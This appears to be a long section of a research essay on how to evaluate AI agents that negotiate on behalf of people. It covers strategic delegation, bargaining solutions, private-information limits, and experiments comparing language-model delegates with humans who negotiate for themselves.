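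For example, suppose each unit costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is 20 minus the total number of units the two firms produce. If the owners ran the firms themselves, each would produce half the difference between 10 (20 minus the unit cost of 10) and the rival's output. Both firms do this only when each produces 3.33 units, so the price is $13.33 and each owner earns $11.11.

Now suppose one owner makes the manager's pay depend 75% on profit and 25% on sales revenue. Costs reduce only the profit part, so the manager acts as if each unit cost $7.50 and produces more. The rival manager expects this and produces less. The table shows how the profits change.

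| Unit cost on which each manager acts | Units produced | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $10 | 3.33, 3.33 | $13.33 | $11.11, $11.11 |
| $7.50, $10 | 5, 2.5 | $12.50 | $12.50, $6.25 |
| $8, $8 | 4, 4 | $12.00 | $8, $8 |

An owner who does this alone gains $1.39, so both owners have a reason to do it. The last row shows the equilibrium, in which each manager's pay depends 80% on profit and 20% on sales. An owner who went back to rewarding profit alone would earn $7.11 instead of $8.

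The owners' preferences never changed, and the managers did exactly what their contracts rewarded, yet each owner is $3.11 worse off than under direct play. The loss exists because each owner could use a manager to influence the other firm. The individual alignment measure of Sourbut and colleagues would score both managers below perfect because their goals differ from the owners', even though each owner deliberately chose that difference.

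Consumers buy 8 units at $12 each instead of 6.67 at $13.33, which raises their gain from about $22 to $32, while the owners together lose about $6. Only the owners are principals here, so an evaluation that scores only principals would record a loss even though consumers and owners taken together are better off.

The result also depends on which instructions the owners can give. If demand is certain and an owner can order a manager to produce exactly 3.33 units, the rival can't influence that quantity and does best to produce 3.33 as well. The outcome of direct play, with profits of $11.11, is then also an equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners who are unsure of demand wouldn't want such rigid orders, because a manager needs room to respond to the market. They also show that owners have less reason to reward sales as the number of firms grows.

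When firms with somewhat different products compete on price, the effect reverses. A manager who expects a rival to charge more will also charge more, so each owner wants a manager who is known to keep prices high. In an example with two firms, each has unit costs of $10 and sells 20 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Under Fershtman and Judd's formulas, owners who set prices themselves would charge $13.33 and earn $22.22 each. If they instead let managers set prices and choose the managers' incentives, the firms charge $13.64 and the owners earn $23.14 each. Delegation here raises the owners' profits through higher prices for customers. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found the same contrast, with delegation moving quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion.

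### Misreporting to one's own agent

People who use software agents can get the same effect by giving them false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who each enter private figures, such as a production cost, into a learning agent. The agents then play against each other many times, and each agent adjusts until it does about as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. The users' results depend on their true figures, whatever they told the agents.

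One of their examples is the quantity competition above on a smaller scale. Converted to the same numbers, a firm with a true cost of $10 does best to tell its agent that the cost is $7.50, as long as the rival is honest. The agent's reported goal then differs from the firm's real one, so the agent produces too much, but the rival's agent learns to cut back, and the firm earns $12.50. When both firms misreport, they settle on a reported cost of $8 and earn $8 each, as with the managers. Fershtman and Judd had to assume that the managers know each other's contracts. Here neither side needs to see the other's instructions, because the agents react to each other's past behaviour.

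Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. In another of the paper's games, one user gets 2 if both are honest, but a particular pair of misreports makes both users better off, with payoffs close to 3 and 4. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, a user who misreports alone can raise their average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3. If both users misreport as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest.

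Rules designed to reward honesty may stop doing so when people delegate to learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so someone bidding in person does best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that users have a reason to misreport their values to their learning agents in such auctions. In first-price auctions, where bidding one's true value in person is a bad idea, they report that users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

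These are mathematical results about what agents learn in the long run, and they don't show that users lie to their agents. They also apply less directly to a language model that negotiates once from a prompt, because its opponent has no past rounds to learn from. But they mean that a test like the chip game, in which researchers write the true values into the delegate's prompt, measures how well the delegate serves an honest user. Users who write their own prompts might enter different values.

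### When to freeze the instructions

To measure how good the delegates are, an evaluator should hold their instructions fixed. Each delegate gets its principal's true preferences and the same information the principal has in the baseline, where the principals play directly. Any remaining difference in outcomes then comes from how the delegates act.

To find out what happens once people can delegate, an evaluator should let the principals write the instructions and revise them after seeing the results, until nobody wants another change. This matters most when the other side can see the instructions or learn them from repeated play. The evaluator should keep both the preferences used for scoring and the list of permitted instructions fixed throughout. The list matters because the two owners could earn $11.11 or $8 depending on whether they could dictate quantities.

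If both managers were instructed to maximise profit, holding those instructions fixed would give a delegation effect of zero. If the owners could choose the managers' incentives, the effect would be minus $3.11 for each owner. Both figures are correct, and more skilled managers would not remove the loss.

Kolumbus and Nisan call a game *manipulation-free* if no user can gain by misreporting while everyone else is honest. This definition suggests a test of whether a result obtained with preferences held fixed would hold in practice. An evaluator can start with truthful instructions for everyone and let one principal at a time rewrite theirs. If nobody gains, the principals have no reason to abandon the truthful instructions. The two firms fail this test, because either owner can raise profits from $11.11 to $12.50 by rewriting their instructions while the other's stay truthful.

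## Comparing delegates with an ideal bargain

Once researchers have fixed the principals' preferences, they can compute the best available agreement without running any negotiation. They need a list of possible agreements, each principal's utility for each agreement, and the disagreement point. Delegates can fall short of this ideal by wasting gains that both principals could have had, or by agreeing to a lopsided division. Waste is fairly easy to measure, but judging a division requires a view of what is fair.

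### Two issues and three solutions

Suppose A and B must divide two issues, such as a budget and a block of machine time, and can split each in any proportion. The first issue is worth 60 points to A and 20 to B, and the second is worth 20 to A and 60 to B. Each side earns points in proportion to its share of an issue, and both get nothing if they don't reach an agreement.

The largest joint gain comes from giving each issue to whoever values it more, which yields 60 + 60 = 120. Delegation games define welfare as an average, so the maximal welfare here is 60. Tracing the Pareto frontier starts with B holding everything, for gains of (0, 80), with A's gain written first. Issues then move to A, beginning with the one on which A gains most for each point B loses. The first transfer leads to (60, 60) and the second to (80, 0). The same procedure works for any number of issues as long as their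 values are additive.

Three bargaining solutions are in common use for picking a point on this frontier.

- The *Nash solution* makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. It comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives both people the same fraction of the most they could have got without leaving the other worse off than under no agreement. It comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.
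- The *egalitarian solution* gives both people the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Kalai introduced the family of rules it belongs to in 1977, and Kalai and Samet (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended that family to larger groups.

In this game, all three solutions give (60, 60). If the second issue is worth only 30 to B instead of 60, the frontier runs from (0, 50) through (60, 30) to (80, 0), and the largest joint gain is 90. Every solution still gives B the whole second issue, but they divide the first issue differently.

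| Solution | A's part of the first issue | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 87% | 52.2 | 32.6 | 84.8 |
| Egalitarian | 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |

The Nash solution is (60, 30), where the product of the gains is 1,800. Giving B a tenth of the first issue lowers the product to 54 × 32 = 1,728, and giving A a tenth of the second lowers it to 62 × 27 = 1,674. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each receives about 65% of the most they could get, which is 80 for A and 50 for B. B bears the whole loss from caring less about the second issue under the Nash solution, but A bears half of it under the egalitarian solution.

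Nash derived the product rule from four conditions. The solution must waste nothing, treat people in symmetrical positions equally, stay the same if agreements they would not have chosen are removed, and not depend on the units of each person's utility. To see why these conditions lead to (60, 30), we can measure A's gain in units of 60 and B's in units of 30, so that this point becomes (1, 1). No available agreement then has a total above 2. If A and B could choose any pair of gains totalling at most 2, their positions would be symmetrical and the solution would be (1, 1). The real options are a subset of these pairs and include (1, 1), so it remains the solution.

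Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition about disappearing agreements with the condition that nobody loses when the options expand in their favour. Both sound reasonable, but no solution that meets Nash's other requirements satisfies both. An evaluator therefore has to choose between them, and should do so before seeing any results.

### Waste and division

Suppose the delegates agree that A gets three quarters of the first issue and B gets everything else, for gains of (45, 35). Measured against the egalitarian solution, A's delegate did well, because A gains 7.5 points more than under that solution. Measured against the Nash solution, the same delegate gave up a quarter of the gain A should have had. A also gains about 7 points less than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The deal is still on the frontier, so neither principal could have gained more without the other gaining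 less.

If the delegates had instead split both issues down the middle, the gains would be (40, 25), and each principal could have gained 30% more. This outcome fails under all three solutions. An evaluation should therefore report the distance from the frontier separately from how the gains are divided. One way to measure the distance is to increase both gains by the same proportion until they reach the frontier. By this measure, the even split is 77% of the way to the frontier and the (45, 35) deal is 100% of the way. Rescaling either principal's utility does not change these percentages.

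A more common measure is the share of the largest joint gain that a deal achieves, but it can count an efficient division as wasteful. The (45, 35) deal produces 80 of a possible 90 points, an apparent loss of 11%, although no other division of the two issues would be better for both. The missing 10 points are a real loss only if A and B can also pay each other. If a point is worth a dollar to both, A could take the whole first issue and pay B $15, leaving each with 45. Such payments are central to most negotiations over several issues, including mergers and labour contracts, as Figueroa notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026). With these payments, all three solutions agree on 45 each. Nash showed that his solution gives both sides the same profit when they can use money this way.

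Without money, the egalitarian solution needs utilities that are comparable between people, and *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* builds this requirement into its definition of equal compensation. Doubling all of B's points, from 20 and 30 to 40 and 60, doesn't change the agreements that the other two solutions recommend, but the egalitarian solution then gives A the whole first issue instead of 62.5% of it. The egalitarian solution suits participants who are paid by the point and is a poor choice for simulated users who rate outcomes from one to ten.

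### The cost of private information

Nash assumed that both bargainers know each other's preferences completely. Principals seldom do, and their delegates may not either. Without that knowledge, even perfect negotiators may be unable to reach the full ideal, as *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved for a single seller and a single buyer.

In their model, the buyer and seller each know their own price limit but have only a probability distribution for the other's. If the ranges of possible limits overlap and have no gaps, no bargaining rules can produce a sale every time the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone takes part expecting to lose. This is because both sides have an incentive to hold out for a better price. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules would have to reward both sides for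 revealing their true limits, and those rewards would add up to more than the total gains from the sales.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer's limit is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so the average potential gain is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any equilibrium, the limits of the pairs who trade must differ by at least 1/2 on average. Trading in every worthwhile case would lower that average to 1/3, so the bargainers must forgo the smallest gains. Under the best possible rules, a sale occurs only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

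Each difference d has probability density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1. This equals 9/64, or about 84% of the full-information ideal of 1/6. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) also reports the 9/64 figure. The missing 16% is due to private information, so an evaluation that uses the full-information ideal will wrongly attribute it to the delegates.

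Under these best rules, 44% of worthwhile sales fall through. The share of gains lost is much smaller, because the failed sales are the ones with the least to gain. Counting failed deals would therefore make perfect bargainers look far worse than measuring lost gains would.

The house sale from the opening example could be one of those failures. Suppose the owner and the buyer each believe the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000. They again name prices simultaneously, and any sale takes place at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game that reaches the 84% limit. In that equilibrium, an owner who would accept $225,000 asks for about $241,700, and a buyer who would pay $235,000 offers about $231,700, so the sale fails.

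The 84% limit depends on conditions that an evaluator can accidentally violate. For example, if the seller's lowest acceptable price can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's highest can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. A test that draws these prices from a few round numbers may therefore not be subject to the limit. The limit also assumes equilibrium play. Two delegates that told each other the truth could exceed 84%, though either principal might then gain by switching to a delegate that bluffs.

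A fixed price is also a useful lower reference. In the standard example, offering both sides a take-it-or-leave-it price of 1/2 captures a gain of 1/8, or 75% of the potential gain. Delegates that exchange ten messages and capture the same 75% have done no better than the fixed price. Kang and Vondrák prove that when both limits come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average always captures at least half of the potential gain.

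### An equilibrium as the benchmark

The 84% limit applies to the best possible rules. For a particular set of rules, researchers can calculate how fully rational players with the same information would bargain. They usually use a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which players revise their beliefs correctly as offers arrive and always choose the best response given those beliefs.

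*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses this benchmark for a supply contract. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. Each side also has a discount factor, which reduces the value of a late agreement. With a factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round is worth 81% of what it would be worth in the first. The prompts disclosed all of this except the buyer's demand, but did not explain how to bargain.

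Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against copies of themselves, 2,160 times in all.

| | Equilibrium | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in agreement | 100% | 98.9% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of the largest joint gain | 100% | 95.4% |
| The same share after discounting for delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with an immediate, perfect agreement, the agents lost 33.8% of the gain after discounting. Rational players would have lost 3.6% because of what the seller doesn't know, so about 30 percentage points come from how the agents bargained. Most of that loss is from delay, and its size depends on discount factors the researchers chose. A round between two agents takes seconds, so the study treats the discounted figures as a stress test. Leaving delay aside, the agents fell 4.6 points short of the perfect agreement.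 Of those points, 2.9 came from poor contract terms, 1.1 from failed deals, and 0.6 from deals that lost money for one side.

The benchmark also helps explain the delay. In equilibrium, a seller who goes first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer counters, so the reply reveals the buyer's demand. The models playing sellers instead opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two demand levels, which suits neither type of buyer.

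An equilibrium also predicts how the gain will be divided, and the division can be far from equal. When the seller is much more patient than the buyer, it predicts that the buyer will get about 13% of the gain, but the agents playing buyers got 40%. When the buyer is much more patient, it predicts 91% for the buyer, but those agents got only 71%. A patient buyer's delegate that gets 71% seems like a tough bargainer compared with an equal split, but it falls short of the equilibrium by a fifth of the total gain.

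The study argues against judging delegates by how closely they resemble human negotiators. The agent's offers and concessions become the firm's contract, so the firm needs to know whether the agent served its interests. In experiments the study cites, language models reproduced human errors in ordering stock, so resemblance can even be a fault. Researchers can compare the outcome with an equilibrium to tell whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side or destroyed it.

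This is a good argument against scoring behaviour by its likeness to people's, but not against a direct-play baseline, which compares the principals' results rather than how anyone bargains. An agent could bargain in a way no human would and still leave its principal better or worse off than negotiating in person. Comparing the agent with the equilibrium can't show which, because people don't play the equilibrium either.

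A delegate can depart from the equilibrium and still do well. When the three providers' best models played each other, Gemini-3-Pro took the largest share as a buyer, 67%, and was also the buyer furthest from the equilibrium division. An equilibrium strategy is the best response to opponents who also play the equilibrium, but these opponents did not play it. The benchmark is also hard to extend. The published theory covered only negotiations that the seller opens, so the researchers had to derive the buyer-first case themselves. In games with several equilibria, an evaluator must also justify choosing one of them.

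### When agents learn more about each other

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reach better deals when they can see each other's private limits. The experiments used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They kept the models, preferences and rules fixed and changed only what each agent knew about the others. In the main tests, every agent in a market was a separate copy of the same model, instructed to maximise its own gain.

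The study used three markets. In resource trade, two agents exchange goods that they value differently. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price. In the *double auction*, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing the others'. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is high enough. At the lowest of three disclosure levels, agents know only their own values. Coarse disclosure adds a hint, such as the ranking of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs, and full disclosure adds the exact numbers.

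The researchers score each market with three measures.

- W, realised performance, is the score of the final outcome on a scale from no trade (0) to the best possible outcome (1).
- Q, candidate quality, is the score of the best acceptable deal that anyone proposed. In the auction, it is the score if every worthwhile pair had traded, whatever prices they named.
- L, the realisation gap, is Q − W, the value that agents identified but did not obtain.

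In trade and auctions, the score is the joint gain, so W compares that gain with the ideal baseline. Q and L help locate the loss. A low Q means nobody found a good deal, while a high L means the agents had a good deal within reach but settled for less.

Full disclosure made the auctions worse for nine of the ten models.

| Model | Share of maximum gain, coarse disclosure | Share of maximum gain, full disclosure |
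|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Q stayed above 99% for every model in both conditions, so nearly all of the loss is in L. The right buyers and sellers met, but their prices didn't. Once sellers could see how much buyers would pay, every model asked for more above its cost, and all but one of the models offered less as buyers. If a seller with a cost of 30 asks for 60 and a buyer with a value of 70 bids 45, they lose a gain of 40. The damage was greatest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, which left the most room to be greedy. (A high Q is less impressive in the auction than elsewhere, because the agents only have to name prices in roughly the right order.)

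The result has a different cause from Myerson and Satterthwaite's, although the two seem to contradict each other. Even when all agents have full information, they can fail to reach the full-information ideal. They no longer need to bluff about their limits, but they can still deadlock over which workable price to name, as the owner and the buyer did when each held out for their best price.

In resource trade, the effect of exact values varied by model. They lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the maximum from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. Part of GPT-6 Sol's loss came from counteroffers that improved the proposer's own position while shrinking the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, that agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum and the first agent's fell by 22.5%, so the second agent's principal would have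 no reason to complain about its delegate. When the agents had ten resources to trade instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models, probably because good exchanges were much harder to find.

Bargaining over one price needs a different score, because every deal produces the same joint gain. Erdogan and colleagues use the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. In the house sale, $230,000 would score 1 and $234,000 would score 0.36. With six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100% but lowered its average score from 0.71 to 0.17, because most of the deals were very lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues report agreement rates separately, so readers can distinguish lopsided deals from failed negotiations, both of which lower the average score.

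### Matching the information

These results show how much it matters to give delegates the same information that their principals have in the baseline. If people who know only the rankings would capture 90% of the available gain in the auctions, then delegating to Claude Opus 5.5, which captured 94.6% with the same rankings, would help by 4.6 percentage points. If the evaluator had given the agents exact values and the people only rankings, the same model would appear to leave its principals 25.9 points worse off.

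The ideal baseline can't reveal this error because it stays at 100% whatever the agents know. Opus's shortfall grows from 5.4 to 35.9 points between the two conditions, but the 35.9-point shortfall alone doesn't show that disclosure caused most of it. An equilibrium benchmark does change with what the agents know, but the evaluator has to solve it again for each condition.

The baseline and the test have to match in what each side knows about the other, as well as in what it knows about its own principal. In smaller auction tests on four models, giving exact values only to the buyers lowered the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to the sellers raised it. Everyone in those auctions knew which side had the extra information, but in the one-sided bargaining tests the other agent did not. This knowledge can change how an agent reads an offer, so it should be the same in the baseline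 and the test.

The number of messages matters too, because agents can learn information through conversation that they weren't given at the start. In one set of trades, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's share of the maximum by 30.6 points when it knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points when it had exact values.

Agents' beliefs about the possible limits also need to match the cases they face. In the bargaining tests, the prompts described both limits as equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 100, but the researchers had kept only pairs for which a workable price existed. In a third of the cases, the limits differed by 15 or less. For agents who believe the stated range and know only their own limit, the gain-maximising rules of Myerson and Satterthwaite produce a sale only when the limits differ by at least 20, so they would produce no sale in these cases.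 An agent that missed such a deal may therefore have bargained sensibly given its prompt.

Sometimes delegation changes what the parties know, as when both agents run on a platform that shows each the other's limit. The extra disclosure is then part of the effect of delegating, so an evaluator should run the delegates twice, once with the principals' information and once with the platform's. In the auctions, the second run would come out 30.5 points lower for Claude Opus 5.5. The platform could recover that loss without changing the model by showing rankings instead of exact limits. It could also give the exact values to a mediator. When Erdogan and colleagues had another copy of the model propose trades to maximise the joint gain, exact values brought the results close to the maximum, although the same values had lowered the gains of agents who negotiated directly.

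## Comparing delegates with people who negotiate for themselves

None of these calculations shows how the principals would have done on their own. To find out, researchers have to get people to play.

### Setting up direct play

In the cleanest design, researchers use induced values to fix participants' preferences, then randomly assign each participant to negotiate personally or through a delegate. Both arms use the same cases, including the same price limits. The difference in average outcomes between the arms is an estimate of the delegation effect.

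Random assignment matters because people who choose to delegate differ from people who don't. If nervous bargainers are the most likely to delegate, they may get worse deals than people who negotiate for themselves, even if their delegates helped them. Conditions other than who negotiates must also match, because each mismatch biases the result.

| Mismatch | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| People play for trivial sums | They try less hard, so delegates look better than they are |
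| People have too little time for each turn | Delegates look better |
| Software does the arithmetic for delegates but not for people | Delegates look better |
| People can talk to each other and delegates can't | Delegates look worse |
| People learn over several rounds and delegates start afresh | Delegates look worse |
| One arm knows more about the other side | Either direction, as in the auctions |

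The counterparts need the most thought in this comparison. Suppose many pairs of owners and buyers negotiate house sales, and each pair can jointly gain up to $10,000. The table shows hypothetical average gains, with the owner's first.

| | Buyer in person | Buyer's delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in person | $4,000, $4,000 | $2,500, $5,500 |
| Owner's delegate | $5,500, $2,500 | $3,500, $3,500 |

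If both sides delegate, each loses $500 compared with direct play. But an owner who delegates alone gains $1,500, and an owner who stops delegating while the buyer continues loses $1,000. A study that ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show the $500 loss but not why people keep delegating. A study that tested delegates only against people negotiating for themselves would show a benefit, but that benefit disappears when both sides delegate.

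### The same game with people and with machines

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people and machines play identical copies of the chip-trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain when the first sells blue chips to the second for green ones. Each player proposes three trades, and the other two accept or decline.

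The ideal baseline is the division of chips with the largest joint gain among those that leave nobody worse off than at the start. Private information makes this division unattainable.

The 216 human players, in groups of three, played 144 games with two, three or four colours. They kept whatever they gained in one of their two games, and the interface calculated what each trade would be worth to them. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of *Bayesian agents*. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game. It assigns a probability to every set of values the other players might have, rules out the sets that conflict with the trades those players accept or decline, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

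The Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the ideal gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o and 42–45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the three-colour games, people captured 59% and GPT-4o 62%. If joint gain is the only measure, replacing three people with three copies of GPT-4o would have made almost no difference.

People and GPT-4o reached that result in different ways, though. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. It also traded too early. In the study's example of this kind of mistake, a player accepts a trade worth $1.80 and then has too few red chips left for one worth $2.00.

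Because the groups were never mixed, a principal can infer little from the 62% about how a GPT-4o delegate would do against two people or two Bayesian agents. Those opponents would probably have accepted its generous offers and given little back. Qian and colleagues warn that such an agent invites exploitation.

Both language models date from 2024, so these percentages are not a guide to current delegates. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and over 30 models, found that more capable agents increase the joint gain and also take more of it from weaker counterparts. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the comparison for each new model and record what each principal gets as well as the total.

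### Access to an AI that can make the moves

Zhu and colleagues used the same game in their experiment. Each of the 81 groups played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI access in each. The *Advisor* suggested moves, which players could change. The *Coach* commented on players' drafts, and the *Delegate* made the moves. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, but if they used the Delegate, they couldn't veto its moves. The other players couldn't see which moves came from the AI.

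Human groups without AI achieved 0.537 of the ideal gain, and simulated groups made up entirely of the researchers' agents achieved 0.595. The table shows how each kind of AI access changed the human groups' share.

| Access | Change in the group's share | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

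If access to the Delegate made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Correcting for the three comparisons the researchers made raises that to ten in a hundred, so the evidence suggests a benefit but does not establish one. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects reliably. With a standard error of 0.04, it would usually have missed a true gain of 0.04.

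When asked what they would use in another game, 44% of the participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% no AI at all. They favoured the Advisor even though another arrangement seemed to earn them more. Many of those who preferred the Advisor said they liked to keep control.

### A borrowed baseline

The 0.537 came from participants in the earlier study by Qian and colleagues, so nobody was randomly assigned to play with or without AI. Any difference between the two groups of participants could therefore account for some of the 0.084. Zhu and colleagues say that recruitment, pay and game rules were identical, but they give a base payment of $10 and the earlier paper gives $4. The earlier participants also played two games in half an hour, while the new ones played three in just under an hour.

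It is also unclear whether the baseline of 0.537 covers only four-colour games, the hardest of the three versions. The AI's prompts mention four colours, and 0.537 matches the bottom of the 54–69% range, where four-colour games should fall. But Zhu and colleagues count 72 baseline groups, the total for all three versions in the earlier study, and only 24 of those groups played four-colour games. If the baseline includes the easier versions, in which people did better, it should be higher than 0.537 and the gain from the Delegate correspondingly smaller.

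Comparing the new games with each other avoids the problem. The same groups captured 0.078 more of the ideal gain with the Delegate than with the Advisor. This is better evidence that the form of assistance matters, but it doesn't show how either form compares with direct play. A fourth game without AI, placed at random among the other three, would have allowed that comparison.

### What voluntary use does to the estimate

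In the Delegate games, players let the AI make about half of their proposals and a quarter of their decisions to accept or decline. About 35% of players never used it to make a proposal. The 0.084 is therefore the effect of having the option to delegate, which may differ from the effect of actually delegating.

To estimate the second effect, the researchers divided the average gain per player, 0.028 (a third of the group's 0.084), by the share of players who had used the Delegate for at least one proposal, 64.6%, which gives 0.043. This assumes that access did nothing for the players who didn't use it. If access did help them, the estimate for the users includes their gain too.

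The study's other main finding is that the Delegate may have helped players who didn't use it. Players who made all their own proposals in Delegate games each captured 0.218 of the ideal gain, about 22% more than the 0.179 captured by players in the baseline. Zhu and colleagues call this a spillover and suggest that the Delegate's good offers improved the market for everyone. Players who used the Delegate captured 0.201, which is 0.022 above the baseline. That is about half the estimate obtained by dividing the average gain across all players by the share who used the Delegate. By these figures, the third of players who made all their own proposals received about half of the total benefit.

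The spillover is uncertain too. Its p-value is 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after, and the unassisted players had chosen to go without help, so they may have been better at the game. Advisor games contained about as many good AI offers as delegate games, yet their unassisted players did no better than the baseline. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection probably explains part of the result. Requiring randomly chosen players to delegate would separate the spillover from self-selection.

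### The human filter

All three kinds of access used the same model, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a *human filter* in the other two. The Delegate's offers reached the other players unaltered, but players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. After hearing from the Coach, only about 30% changed their offer, and they kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

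The trades that went through support only part of this explanation.

| | Accepted AI-assisted offers | Average joint gain | Accepted manual offers | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 158 | $3.20 | 157 | $2.68 |
| Delegate games | 160 | $3.29 | 186 | $3.11 |

The AI-assisted offers were almost as numerous and as valuable in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games, even though players could change what the Advisor suggested. Multiplying out the figures in the table shows that nearly 90% of the extra value in Delegate games came from offers that people wrote themselves. The filter may still matter if people learned from the Delegate's offers how to make better ones. Alternatively, players may have handed over the turns they found hard and kept the easy ones.

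Time pressure is another possible cause. The AI took about ten and a half seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds to make a proposal. In the Advisor and Coach games, waiting for the AI used up time that players needed to think about its advice. Pausing the clock while the AI works would remove this difference.

### Deciding in advance

Before language models could negotiate, researchers studied people who programmed simple machines to act for them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) asked people to choose between their own interest and the group's, either as the driver of a car or as the person programming it. People cooperated more when programming the car than when driving it. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of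 Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through a human representative.

The proposed explanation is that programming a machine makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. If so, the benefit comes from deciding ahead of time, and a person might get it without a machine. An evaluator can test this by adding a third group of people who write down a binding plan before the game and then carry it out themselves. If they cooperate as much as the people with machines, planning explains the gain in cooperation.

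More cooperation doesn't always mean a better outcome. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 460 people in groups of four. Each person starts with 40 coins and can put some into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 80 coins, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that they lose it.

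If a group gives exactly 80 coins, split equally, each member keeps 20. If the group gives nothing, each member has an even chance of keeping 40, which also averages 20. Members do worse when the group narrowly misses 80. If it gives 78, it has 82 coins left and an even chance of losing them all, so each member keeps only about 10 on average.

In some groups, people chose how much to give each round. In other groups, each person programmed an agent with rules for how much to give, based on what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. The agent could switch to a second set of rules once the account reached a chosen level, but its owner couldn't change anything during the game.

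When players could give 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents contributed significantly more than groups without them. They averaged almost 92 coins in the first game and 80 in a second, for which players could reprogram their agents. They reached the target no more often, because their totals varied widely and many fell short. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, delegation didn't significantly raise contributions, and it lowered the success rate. About half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of those playing directly.

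In the first version, delegation would have looked successful if judged by contributions. Judging it by the principals' final payoffs would have shown that the extra contributions produced no extra success. An earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found more favourable results, but it used larger groups and a 90% risk of losing everything, which makes reaching the target far more worthwhile.

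The failures occurred because these agents could make up a shortfall only if their rules provided for it, whereas people playing directly can look at the account in round nine and top it up. A language model can also react to an unexpected shortfall, so the result doesn't carry over to current delegates. It does show how much a comparison can depend on whether both arms can adjust during the game.

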